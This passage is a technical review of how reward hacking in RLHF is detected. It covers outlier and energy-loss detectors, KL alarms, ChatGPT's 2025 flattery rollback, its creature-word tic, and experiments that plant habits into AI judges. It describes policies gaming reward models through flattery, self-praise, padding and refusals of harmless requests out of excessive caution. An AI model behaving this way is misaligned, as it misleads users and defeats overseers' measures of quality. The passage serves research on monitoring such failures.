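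The paper proposes stopping a run when the latest change in the index is more than ten times the average of all earlier changes. Steady drift would never trigger this rule. If the index grows by the same amount at every evaluation, the ratio is always 1. If the changes themselves keep growing, in the pattern 1, 3, 5, 7, the ratio settles near 2. Comparing each batch with the previous one has the same flaw. A threshold on the total increase since the start would avoid this flaw. The paper also acknowledges that its monitoring has some delay and requires generating responses to a test set.

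In an experiment on Llama2-7B, using MOP to decide when to stop training produced a substantially better policy than completing the run with the ordinary reward model. It also beat training with a KL penalty on both AlpacaFarm and Anthropic-Helpful. The alarm therefore came early enough to preserve some quality. But stopping early at any point could help if the run would later collapse, so a fair test would compare MOP with stopping at a step chosen in advance, or with an alarm on response length.

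### What GPT-4 counted as exploitation

The claim that outliers are responses that exploit the reward model depends on knowing which responses exploit it. Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 to label each response yes, no or invalid. Their prompt lists signs of exploitation, including severe repetition, refusal of harmless requests out of excessive caution, and extensive departure from the question.

Some of the resulting failures are obvious. One policy answered "Are there any weird Christmas traditions?" with a few traditions and then several rounds of holiday wishes. Another, asked about keeping a chinchilla as a pet, refused, saying it could not support harmful or illegal behavior. Across four models and fifteen datasets, responses that GPT-4 labelled as exploited were much farther from the starting model's responses than other responses were. This is good evidence that the detector finds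 repetitive, evasive and irrelevant answers.

The comparison isn't evidence about subtler forms of drift. The labelling prompt doesn't mention bold text, lists, flattery, unjustified confidence or overused words. A concise answer that wrongly agrees with the user would probably be labelled normal, and if it were also close to the starting model's responses, the comparison would count it as a success for the detector. The labels for padding may also be too lenient, since the prompt specifies *severe* repetition. A developer worried about flattery would need a separate set of labelled flattering responses to test whether MOP detects them.

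The detector also depends on the bottleneck. In an ordinary reward model, the representations were more scattered, and outliers did not reliably correspond to exploited responses. A developer who already has an ordinary reward model would therefore have to train an InfoRM model as well, though the InfoRM model could then monitor a policy trained against either reward model. In a comparison of distance measures on Llama2-7B, Mahalanobis distance clearly separated the exploited responses, but Euclidean and cosine distance did not.

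Another problem arises whichever distance is used. InfoRM calculates the reward from the compressed representation, so a policy can earn a higher reward only by moving its responses in that space. Some of this movement is real improvement, but the reference stays where it was before training. In these runs, policies trained with InfoRM won more comparisons while MOP stayed low, so the improvement apparently stayed within the starting model's normal range. A longer run that taught the policy something new might move its responses outside that range. The developer could recalculate the reference from a later checkpoint after people have approved its responses, but the new reference would include any drift they missed.

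Miao and colleagues also used the distance as a penalty during training, subtracting a multiple of it from each reward. MOP then stayed low, but that is expected when the policy is trained to reduce the distance, so GPT-4's comparisons are better evidence of quality. On Anthropic-Harmless, GPT-4 preferred Llama2-7B trained with the penalty in 39.2% of comparisons and the version without it in 16.3%. On Anthropic-Helpful, where plain InfoRM had shown no decline, the margin was narrower, at 28.2% to 24.2%.

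### Energy loss in the policy's final layer

A detector can also read the policy's own activity, which avoids the need for a second model. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, compare the numbers entering the policy's final layer with those leaving it:

energy loss = sum of absolute values entering − sum of absolute values leaving

If the values entering are 3, −2 and 1, their absolute values sum to 6. If the values leaving are 2, −1 and 1, the sum is 4, so the energy loss is 2. The researchers average this loss over every token in a response. "Energy" here is only a name for the sum, unrelated to the energy score that LeVine and colleagues applied to reward models.

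During PPO training, energy loss rose gradually in Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. It was generally higher for the trained policies' responses than for the starting models', and higher still for responses that GPT-4 labelled as exploited. The researchers explain this with a proof that, under certain assumptions, the upper limit on how closely a response can depend on its prompt falls as energy loss rises. The dependence itself may not fall, however, because it may have been well below the limit all along.

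Energy loss has the opposite problem from MOP as an alarm. It rises from early in training, while the policy may still be improving, so an alarm on any increase would also go off in good runs. The proposed warning sign is an "excessive" increase, but the definition includes no threshold. Energy loss could also rise on the same text, because training changes the policy's weights. A developer could check for this by running the starting model's responses through each new checkpoint. If energy loss on those has risen just as much, the increase reflects a change in the network and is little evidence about the new responses.

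The evidence for energy loss as a penalty is stronger. The penalty subtracts a multiple of the change in energy loss from the reward. GPT-4 compared a Llama3-8B policy trained this way with others on Anthropic-Helpful. It won 76% of comparisons with ordinary PPO and lost 7%. Against PPO with a KL penalty it won 59% and lost 11%, and against PPO with InfoRM it won 40% and lost 21%. Reducing energy loss seems to prevent some of the damage. These comparisons don't show when an alarm based on energy loss would go off, and the same GPT-4 procedure, with the same omissions, was used to label responses as exploited.

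### KL divergence as an alarm

KL divergence takes the least extra computation of these signals because most training code already calculates it, but it doesn't show whether a change is good or bad. If training raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 90% and changes nothing else, the KL divergence is 0.37, the same as if training had instead raised the share of padded answers from 50% to 90%.

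The best-of-n experiments of Coste and colleagues show this weakness of KL alarms clearly, because the KL divergence they report depends only on n, the number of answers sampled per prompt, and not on which reward model picks among them. It reaches about 8.4 at n = 12,500. With noisy labels, picking by the ensemble's average score led to overoptimization within that range, while picking by the lowest score or with the variance penalty did not. An alarm on KL divergence would have gone off at the same n in all three cases, although only picking by the average score led to overoptimization.

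Experience with KL penalties also suggests that no single alarm threshold would suit every run. Coste and colleagues needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization of a single reward model with the penalty alone, and this noticeably reduced the policy's final quality. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough when combined with a conservative ensemble. In a similar simulation, Miao and colleagues found that coefficients above 0.001 harmed the final result. The right coefficient depends on the reward model's scale and on how soon the reward model becomes unreliable. An alarm threshold would also depend on how soon that happens.

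Even the reported divergence depends on how researchers estimate it. The usual estimate, the average of the log probability ratios, can be negative in a small sample. Coste and colleagues averaged half the square of each log ratio, which is never negative and varies less. The two methods give similar results when the policies are close, but not when they are far apart. For a bell curve that shifts without changing its spread, the squared method estimates a true divergence of 0.1 as 0.105, but a true divergence of 2 as 4 if the calculation uses whole responses. An alarm threshold copied from a study that used a different method may therefore trigger much earlier or later than intended.

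Narrow habits barely change the KL divergence. If a word spreads from 1 in 1,000 responses to 1 in 20, that can add as little as about 0.15. In a run whose total divergence is 20, this is less than 1%, though a regular user would soon notice a word that had become fifty times as common.

KL divergence is more useful for deciding when to test than when to stop training. A developer could collect human comparisons each time the square root of the divergence grows by 1, which would space the tests by how far the policy has moved rather than by training time. In the worked example based on the formula of Gao and colleagues, where quality peaked at a divergence of 20, this would have placed four tests before the peak and a fifth shortly after it.

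## Flattery and creature words in ChatGPT, 2025 to 2026

Most of the evidence on detectors comes from research models. Companies publish much less about how they train commercial assistants, but OpenAI has explained two unintended changes in ChatGPT. An update in April 2025 made it flatter its users, and from late 2025 OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often.

### An update that users liked in testing

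OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users immediately complained of absurd praise. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, describes a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", which ChatGPT said had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before each conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

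In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the use of memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment and published no training runs with individual changes left out, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the ratings contributed.

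An extra signal can reverse the direction of training. Suppose, as an invented example, that a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a plain one on the main reward but 0.3 higher on users' ratings. If the main reward has a weight of 70% and users' ratings 30%, the flattering answer scores 0.05 lower overall, but with equal weights it scores 0.05 higher. If the starting model gives each answer half the time and β is 0.05, the best policy gives the flattering answer 27% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second.

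Before release, OpenAI ran fixed evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations mostly concerned malicious users. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small number of users and compare their behavior with other users', people seemed to like the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it stood out among a handful of candidates and that users were more likely to return to it daily.

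Some expert testers who talked with the model told OpenAI that its behavior "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI's post-mortem, hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the *Times* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a discussion channel about it. In both accounts, OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable numbers than to these warnings. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considered this the biggest mistake.

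The A/B test was a weak check on this update because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, they will probably also prefer the flattering version in a comparison and come back to it the next day. Held-out reward models have the same weakness when they share the errors of the reward model used in training. The experts instead judged whether the model behaved as OpenAI's published principles require.

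### Whether a sycophancy test would have stopped it

OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy in April 2025, although Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022 and Sharma and colleagues had published theirs in 2023. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, asked what such a test would have shown if the company had run one.

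Whether testing would have caught the update depends on the test. The update praised bad ideas, and OpenAI found that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. A test of whether the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects could have missed all of this. The closest published test measured whether feedback on a text becomes more positive when the user likes the text. The updated model, which approved of a soggy cereal cafe, would probably have done badly on that test.

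A test with 1,000 prompts could have detected a five-point rise in the rate of flattery. If a model flatters on 10% of the prompts and its successor on 15%, the difference is 3.4 standard errors. Testing each change separately would have been less useful than testing the combined model. Suppose four changes each add 1.5 percentage points to a rate of 10%. A model with only one of the changes differs from the old model by about one standard error, which looks like noise, whereas the model with all four differs by four standard errors.

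Later measurements suggest that a fixed set of prompts can detect this kind of flattery. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores on a set of messages that resemble real traffic and could elicit a bad response. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its successor, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052, a fall of 64% (lower is better). In early tests on live traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones, so the fixed test was a fair guide to the change users would see. This evidence isn't fully independent, because OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5.

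The GPT-4o in that comparison was the most recent version in August 2025, not the one withdrawn in April. OpenAI has published no score for the withdrawn version on any sycophancy test. A suitable test would probably have flagged that version before release, but this is an inference. There is not enough published data to tell whether the test would have flagged the problem early in training.

The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, so a test that compared the April candidate only with that version would have measured just the latest part of the change. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) quotes a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitting that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. In March, Altman had already received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them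 as no person ever had. Besides the previous version, the developer needs an older one for comparison, or a limit that stays the same from one release to the next.

A bad sycophancy score would have been harder to dismiss than a feeling about the model, but it might not have stopped the release. At the time, OpenAI used its evaluations of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches, and it could have treated a sycophancy score the same way.

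OpenAI promised to treat such behavior as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try certain updates before release. The sycophancy tests were in use by the time it made GPT-5 warmer. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the announcement of that change, which reported no rise in sycophancy compared with the previous GPT-5 personality.

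### The goblins

On 29 April 2026, a year after the rollback, OpenAI explained in *Where the goblins came from* (2026) why its models had developed an odder habit of using goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI was checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked OpenAI to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

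OpenAI did not find this especially alarming. With GPT-5.4, employees and users noticed a bigger increase, and a second investigation found that most of the goblin mentions came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt included an instruction to use playful language that undercuts pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions, so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average response without it.

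The prompt alone did not explain why the habit had grown from one model to the next. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to examine responses generated during reinforcement learning and compare, for each task, the rewards of those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards of those that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to responses with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

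This is good evidence about where the pressure came from, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the words. A response that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways, which the Nerdy reward was supposed to favor. Replacing the goblin with a duller noun and scoring the response again would separate the effect of the word from that of the playfulness. The account also omits the number of datasets and the size of the differences. Both 16 out of 21 and 160 out of 210 give 76.2%, but the second would be much stronger evidence.

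OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may be older than GPT-5.1. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a search of one personal chat history, which found "gremlin" on 23 November 2024, in a conversation with GPT-4o, and "goblin" on 27 March 2025. Nobody has independently confirmed these dates, and one person's chats can't show whether the words were becoming more common. But the dates fit the explanation, because reinforcement learning can only reward words that the model already produces occasionally. Ace Linguist noticed the words in casual chats but not when using Codex in an authoritative tone, and suspected that they came from social media.

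### From one personality to the others

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but over training, mentions of creatures grew by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. The same proportional growth is harder to detect when mentions are rare. If goblin mentions tripled from 1 in 100 responses to 3 in 100 with the Nerdy prompt, and from 1 in 7,800 to 3 in 7,800 without it, a sample of 2,000 Nerdy responses would go from about 20 mentions to about 60. A sample of 2,000 ordinary responses would usually contain at most one mention, even after the increase. A developer who samples each personality separately would therefore see this drift far sooner than one who tests only the default.

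OpenAI attributes the wider spread to a feedback loop. Playful responses earned high rewards, and some of them mentioned creatures. The model therefore learned to mention creatures more often, and some of its responses became examples for later supervised fine-tuning, which made the next model more likely to mention them. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become tics, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

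Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran experiments inspired by this case in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They fine-tuned small open models on responses containing the word "goblin" under a single system prompt, then tested them under other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56% of responses under that prompt and 39% under others. With a playful mentor prompt, the habit was mostly confined to the training prompt, with a gap of 62 points between that prompt and the others. Earlier goblin training with no system prompt removed most of this confinement, shrinking the average gap across three training prompts from 63.5 points to 4.8.

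These results make the feedback loop more plausible, since reusing playful responses as ordinary training examples could have much the same effect as the earlier training. They don't contradict OpenAI's finding of equal relative growth, because Zhao and colleagues measured gaps in percentage points, and by that measure a habit 78 times as common under one prompt would also count as mostly contained. However, their models learned from explicit examples, while ChatGPT's habit began with a reward.

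They also tested a remedy, a KL penalty that keeps the model's responses close to the original ones when there is no system prompt. In Qwen3-4B this reduced goblin mentions under other prompts from 39% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt stayed at about 60%.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's responses. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the instruction became public through a file OpenAI had posted on GitHub.

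Reusing model outputs also makes the next run harder to monitor. As with sycophancy, the starting model may already have the habit, so the developer has to compare the policy with an earlier model that lacked it, or with similar human writing.

### Why a short fixed test missed the habit

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of attempts to reproduce the habit of using creature words, made shortly before OpenAI published its explanation. The tests used fixed prompts and collected ten responses from each model. When asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times. In response to an open question about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins once, and the later models never did. *Goblin Mode* concluded that the evidence counted against training on human feedback as the cause, but OpenAI's explanation soon pointed to a reward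 signal.

The first prompt could hardly have detected the habit, because naming a creature on request is a different task from using one as a metaphor. The sample was also tiny. A word that appears in 1 response in 1,000 will be absent from a set of ten responses 99% of the time. Large volumes of ordinary conversation showed the habit more clearly. The same post quotes the comparison website Arena, which had plotted creature words in its own traffic and confirmed the trend across GPT models. Arena's traffic included no instruction against gremlins.

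### Counting every word

Researchers had named and studied flattery, and published several tests for it, before April 2025, but OpenAI did not measure it before release. Nobody would have written a test for mentions of goblins in advance, so finding that habit would have meant counting every word in the model's outputs and comparing the totals with the previous model's, which amounts to running thousands of tests at once.

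Testing 20,000 words separately at the usual 5% significance level would raise about 1,000 false alarms even if nothing had changed. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests, as Rabanser and colleagues did with images, keeps false alarms rare, but each word then needs stronger evidence. The table shows how many uses of a word the developer would expect at the old rate, in a sample large enough to give about a 90% chance of detecting the increase OpenAI reported. It assumes that the old rate is known precisely and that each use is independent.

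| Word | Increase | Expected uses, testing this word alone | Expected uses, testing 20,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Goblin" | 175% | 6 | 20 |
| "Gremlin" | 52% | 40 | 150 |

Testing all 20,000 words requires only three to four times as much data as testing one. The test would flag "goblin" at 44 uses where 20 were expected, and the new model would produce about 55. If the old model's sample is no larger than the new one's, the expected number has to be about 40 instead of 20.

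Rarer words take more responses to monitor. If a word is used once per 10,000 responses, a developer needs 200,000 responses to expect 20 uses. ChatGPT produces that many quickly, but a training run with 1,024 responses per update would need about 195 updates, and by then the word's frequency could have changed several times over. Rare words are therefore much easier to monitor between releases than within a run, unless the developer samples responses under the conditions in which those words are common.

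A developer who can tolerate a few false alarms needs less data. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged words to 10%. It ranks the words from lowest p-value to highest, finds the last one whose p-value is at most 10% × rank / 20,000, and flags every word up to and including it. If 100 words pass, the cut-off for the last one is 0.0005, which is 200 times as lenient as the strict rule. About ten of the 100 flags would be false, and a person could dismiss them in an afternoon.

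Real but unimportant changes are probably the bigger problem. With millions of responses, almost every word's frequency differs measurably between two models, because users ask about different things in different months. The developer can flag fewer of these changes by giving both models the same prompts and flagging only large increases. The developer also needs to correct for length, because if answers double in length, the share of responses containing any given rare word roughly doubles even when word choice stays the same. OpenAI does not specify in its account whether its 175% figure is per response or per word.

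Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, recommend reporting response length and finding candidate phrases in one sample before testing them in another. Using a second sample matters because the largest apparent increases in the first are partly due to chance. If the first sample yields 50 candidates, the analysis of the second has to correct for only 50 tests. They also propose separately measuring how often a phrase is unwarranted. This requires people to read the phrase in context, since word counts alone could not have shown OpenAI that the mentions of frogs were warranted and the mentions of pigeons were not.

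The comparison that exposed the Nerdy reward could also have been run much earlier. For every word, a developer can check whether responses containing it receive higher rewards than other responses to the same task. If the difference is half a standard deviation of the reward, about 270 pairs of responses, one with the word and one without, would be enough to detect it nine times in ten, even when testing 20,000 words. This would identify words that training is likely to make more common, possibly before they spread. Detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation would take about 6,800 pairs.

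Counting words helps only if someone acts on the results. OpenAI had the 175% figure in November 2025, four months before it retired the Nerdy personality. If it had compared the rewards then, it might have removed the signal before training GPT-5.5. Monitoring only the words that caused an earlier problem is also not enough. In August 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* reported unprompted swearing, based on the experience of its staff and two Reddit threads. These reports are anecdotal, but a monitor that counted only creature words could not have checked them.

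OpenAI's text does not give the absolute rate of goblin mentions at any point. Bogdanovici's *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* lists this among the omissions, along with confidence intervals and the spread across types of task. A rise of 175% could mean going from 4 to 11 responses per million, or from 4 to 11 per thousand. The text also omits the training steps at which mentions began to rise, although OpenAI tracked mentions during training. The November count came early enough to warn about later models, but too late for GPT-5.1 users. Published data are not enough to tell whether a count during training would have caught the habit near its onset.

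## Training runs in which the start of exploitation is known, 2026

Most published accounts of training, including OpenAI's, do not establish when exploitation began. In 2026, several groups of researchers ran experiments that help identify the starting point. Some deliberately introduced a flaw into the score, and others checked the policy's responses against a more reliable measure throughout the run.

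### A flaw planted in an AI judge

The clearest dates come from Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They call their set-up CHERRL, for Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL. An AI judge scored each response against a rubric, and a second judge looked for one particular habit. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO on the combined score:

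training reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the response shows the habit, otherwise 0)

The researchers logged the rubric score separately and used it as the gold reward. This score also comes from an AI judge, so it may have its own biases. Two of the researchers scored a sample of responses by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The four planted habits were using certain words or phrases (such as "empower" or a closing "feel free"), ending with warm reassurance, praising the response itself, and following a rigid three-part format. They resemble habits that developers have seen in practice. The researchers tried each one on two datasets, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for medical questions, for a total of eight runs. The bonus is half the range of the rubric score, which is probably much larger than most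 biases in real reward models, so the exact step counts are a poor guide to how long ordinary drift takes.

### How the researchers dated the onset

In these runs, the onset of exploitation is the first step at which two signals, each smoothed over five steps, have both reached their thresholds. The first signal is the gap between the average training reward and the average rubric score. Because the bonus is either 0 or 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that the second judge found the habit in 20% of responses. The second signal is the share of the highest-scoring responses that match text patterns typical of the habit.

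Any single pair of thresholds would be arbitrary, so the researchers tried three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). They took the most common result among the twelve combinations as the onset, and the earliest and latest results as its range. Six of the eight runs had an onset.

| Dataset and habit | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
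| HealthBench, warm closings | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, phrase | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, word | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The ranges reflect the choice of thresholds, not how much the onset would vary if the researchers repeated the run.

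### Habits that accompany good answers start earlier

The last column of the table gives each habit's odds ratio over the first 60 steps, which is the odds of the habit among good responses (those with a rubric score above 0.5) divided by the odds among bad ones. If 10% of bad responses contain self-praise, an odds ratio of 0.53 means that about 5.6% of good ones do.

Within each dataset, the habit with the highest ratio started first and the one with the lowest started last. The researchers suggest that training reinforces a habit along with the good answers it appears in, while low scores hold back a habit found mostly in bad answers. This would help explain why length and lists have spread so easily in other runs, since longer or better organised answers often are better.

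The evidence that habits with a higher odds ratio start earlier is limited. The researchers repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and concluded that the relationship still held, but at both sizes the VerInstruct format had a higher odds ratio than the HealthBench phrase and started much later. With a bonus of 0.3, the format had a ratio of 0.88 and started at step 316, while the phrase had a ratio of 0.79 and started at step 133. With a bonus of 1.0, the ratios were 0.95 and 0.87, and the starts were at steps 262 and 70. The ratio may therefore predict the order in which habits start within one dataset but not between datasets, and each dataset has only three habits.

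The policy did not learn to exploit warm closings on VerInstruct or the three-part format on HealthBench. The researchers suspect that these habits are too rare in those settings for the policy to discover them during the run. With batches of 1,000 responses, a habit that occurs once in 10,000 would appear about once every ten updates, so training could seldom reward it. Exploitation might have appeared in a longer run, so its absence by step 500 doesn't show that the score is sound.

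### Fast growth from a steady push

In five of the six runs, use of the habit rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the onset. More detailed figures for the HealthBench phrase suggest that its rise was steep but gradual. The share of high-scoring responses containing the phrase reached 20% at step 93, 40% at step 103 and 60% at step 111. Without such detail, a rise this steep looks more like the abrupt transitions that Pan and colleagues found between agents of different sizes.

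As odds, those shares are 0.25, 0.67 and 1.5. The logarithm of the odds rose by 0.098 per step between the first two points and by 0.101 per step between the last two, so each update multiplied the odds by about 1.1, much as in the simple idealisation at the start of this reference. If that rate held throughout, the phrase was in 1% of these responses near step 61 and would have reached 95% near step 136. A chart of percentages would show a developer little change for a long time and then a sharp rise, even though the pressure towards the phrase stayed constant. The outlier share MOP can rise sharply for a similar reason.

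Three points are too few to prove that the growth was this regular. It was nearly as regular with a bonus of 1.0, but with a bonus of 0.3 it slowed between 40% and 60%.

A word count would probably have given an early warning here. By the onset, the second judge was finding the habit in about a fifth of all responses. A phrase that normally appears in 1% of responses would be expected 10 times in 1,000. A test covering two million words and phrases at once, with at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, would flag that phrase at 32 uses, or 3.2%. Extending the trend for the HealthBench phrase backwards puts that rate near step 73, about 18 steps before the onset. Nobody ran this count, and it would need 1,000 high-scoring responses at each check.

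The three-part format grew far more slowly. Its smoothed share rose from 20% at step 171 to 25% at step 224 and 30% at step 311. The researchers attribute this to the format being harder for the model to produce. When they asked Qwen3-4B directly for each habit, it produced the format correctly in 66% of attempts, compared with 95% to 100% for the other habits.

The format's timing was almost the same whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0, while a larger bonus made the HealthBench phrase start much sooner. So the bonus may not have caused much of the format's early growth. The rubric score itself could have favored well-structured answers, as ordinary reward models do. Counting how often the format appears in a run without any bonus would show how much of the growth was due to the bonus.

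In the format run, the measured start of exploitation ranges from step 301 to step 443 depending on the thresholds, so an alarm at step 350 could be classed as *flagged early* or *flagged late*. In the self-praise runs, the range is only 6 or 14 steps wide, so the choice of thresholds hardly matters.

### Scores on fixed tests

The researchers also gave the trained models several fixed tests. IFBench checks whether a model follows precise instructions, and in Arena-Hard an AI judge compares the model's answers with another model's.

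| Training | IFBench, after VerInstruct | Arena-Hard, after VerInstruct | HealthBench, after HealthBench | Arena-Hard, after HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.7 | 10.3 | 42.8 | 10.3 |
| No bonus | 33.3 | 8.5 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| Bonus for words or phrases | 27.3 | 9.5 | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 8.5 |
| Bonus for format | 27.3 | 7.0 | – | – |
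| Bonus for warm closings | – | – | 43.2 | 10.7 |

In training on VerInstruct, the bonus for self-praise cut the IFBench score from 33.3 to 23.7 compared with training without a bonus, but raised the Arena-Hard score from 8.5 to 10.5. A developer choosing on Arena-Hard alone would have picked the model that had learned to praise itself. The researchers suspect that the AI judge in Arena-Hard gives higher scores for some of the same habits. That can't be true of self-praise in general, because the same bonus lowered the Arena-Hard score in training on HealthBench.

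After training on HealthBench, the model with a bonus for the phrase scored 44.4 on medical questions, and the model with a bonus for warm closings scored 43.2. The training would have looked mildly successful, because both scores are slightly better than the starting model's 42.8. The loss is visible only in comparison with the model trained without a bonus, which scored 47.4, and a developer who doesn't know that the judge is flawed has no such model.

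These scores come from finished models, so whether IFBench would have fallen before or after step 478 *cannot be told from published data*.

### Finding the onset in the log

Wang and colleagues built a detector to test whether the onsets could be recovered without the rubric score or any hint about the planted habit. The detector is a language model agent that receives a log of prompts, responses, rubrics and training rewards. It has tools for reading responses from any step, counting patterns and running its own analyses. In its successful searches, it first samples responses from across the run and looks for a pattern that is common late but rare early. It then measures how often the pattern occurs at intermediate steps to narrow down where its frequency began to rise sharply.

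They compared the agent with a general coding agent (Claude Code) and with a simpler monitor that judges each step's responses separately.

| Detector | Runs missed, out of six | Total error in the onsets found (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 120 |
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 0 | 167 |
| Claude Code, with four different models | 0 | 198 to 420 |
| Single-step monitor | 3 | 217 over three runs |
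| Single-step monitor that also sees rewards | 3 | 300 over three runs |

The best agent's estimates were off by a total of 120 steps across the six runs. The format run accounts for 82 of those steps, though the agent's estimate there falls within the range of possible onsets. In each of the other five runs, it was off by 4 to 16 steps.

However, the agent had the complete log and dated the onset after the run had finished. The paper describes the task as offline and retrospective, so its 120 steps are not a delay in raising an alarm. The method relies on late responses in which the habit is obvious, and at step 91 of the HealthBench phrase run, those responses did not exist yet. A comparison that is too coarse can also misdate the onset. In one trace from an earlier version, the agent compared only the first and last checkpoints and put the onset at step 631 instead of 116.

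Running the search live, every ten steps of a 500-step run, would cost around $2.30, at about 5 cents per search. Someone would first have to test the agent on logs cut off at successive steps and measure its false alarms, since fifty searches give it fifty chances to find a pattern that isn't there. The researchers left the two runs without exploitation out of the detection test, so a detector that raises an alarm on every run would also have missed none of the six.

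The comparison with the single-step monitor is somewhat unfair, because that monitor read only three responses from each of 16 steps. If 20% of responses have a habit, three random ones will all lack it about half the time. The monitor's results also varied between repeated trials, with a typical spread of more than 100 steps, compared with about 8 for the best agent. The small sample may have contributed as much to its failures as reading each step in isolation.

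In the HealthBench self-praise run, the agent based on Qwen3.5-397B was only one step off in dating the start of exploitation, but it misidentified the cause as a formatting template. A developer who acted on that report would have corrected the wrong thing.

### Falling quality with no planted flaw

Nobody knows which flaw the policy will exploit in an ordinary run, but researchers can still find the step at which a better judge's scores stop rising. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either a weak or a strong AI judge checking each rubric criterion. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share that three stronger judges all rejected.

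With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. The kinds of mistake hardly changed over training. In about a third of them, a response got credit despite meeting only part of a criterion. The policy exploited the same weaknesses more and more often, which fits steady accumulation better than sudden discovery.

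On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak medical judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The training reward gave no sign of this. To find such a peak without expensive judges, Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure based on the policy's own probabilities. The policy writes ten responses to each prompt with the rubric in view, and the developer then calculates:

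gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

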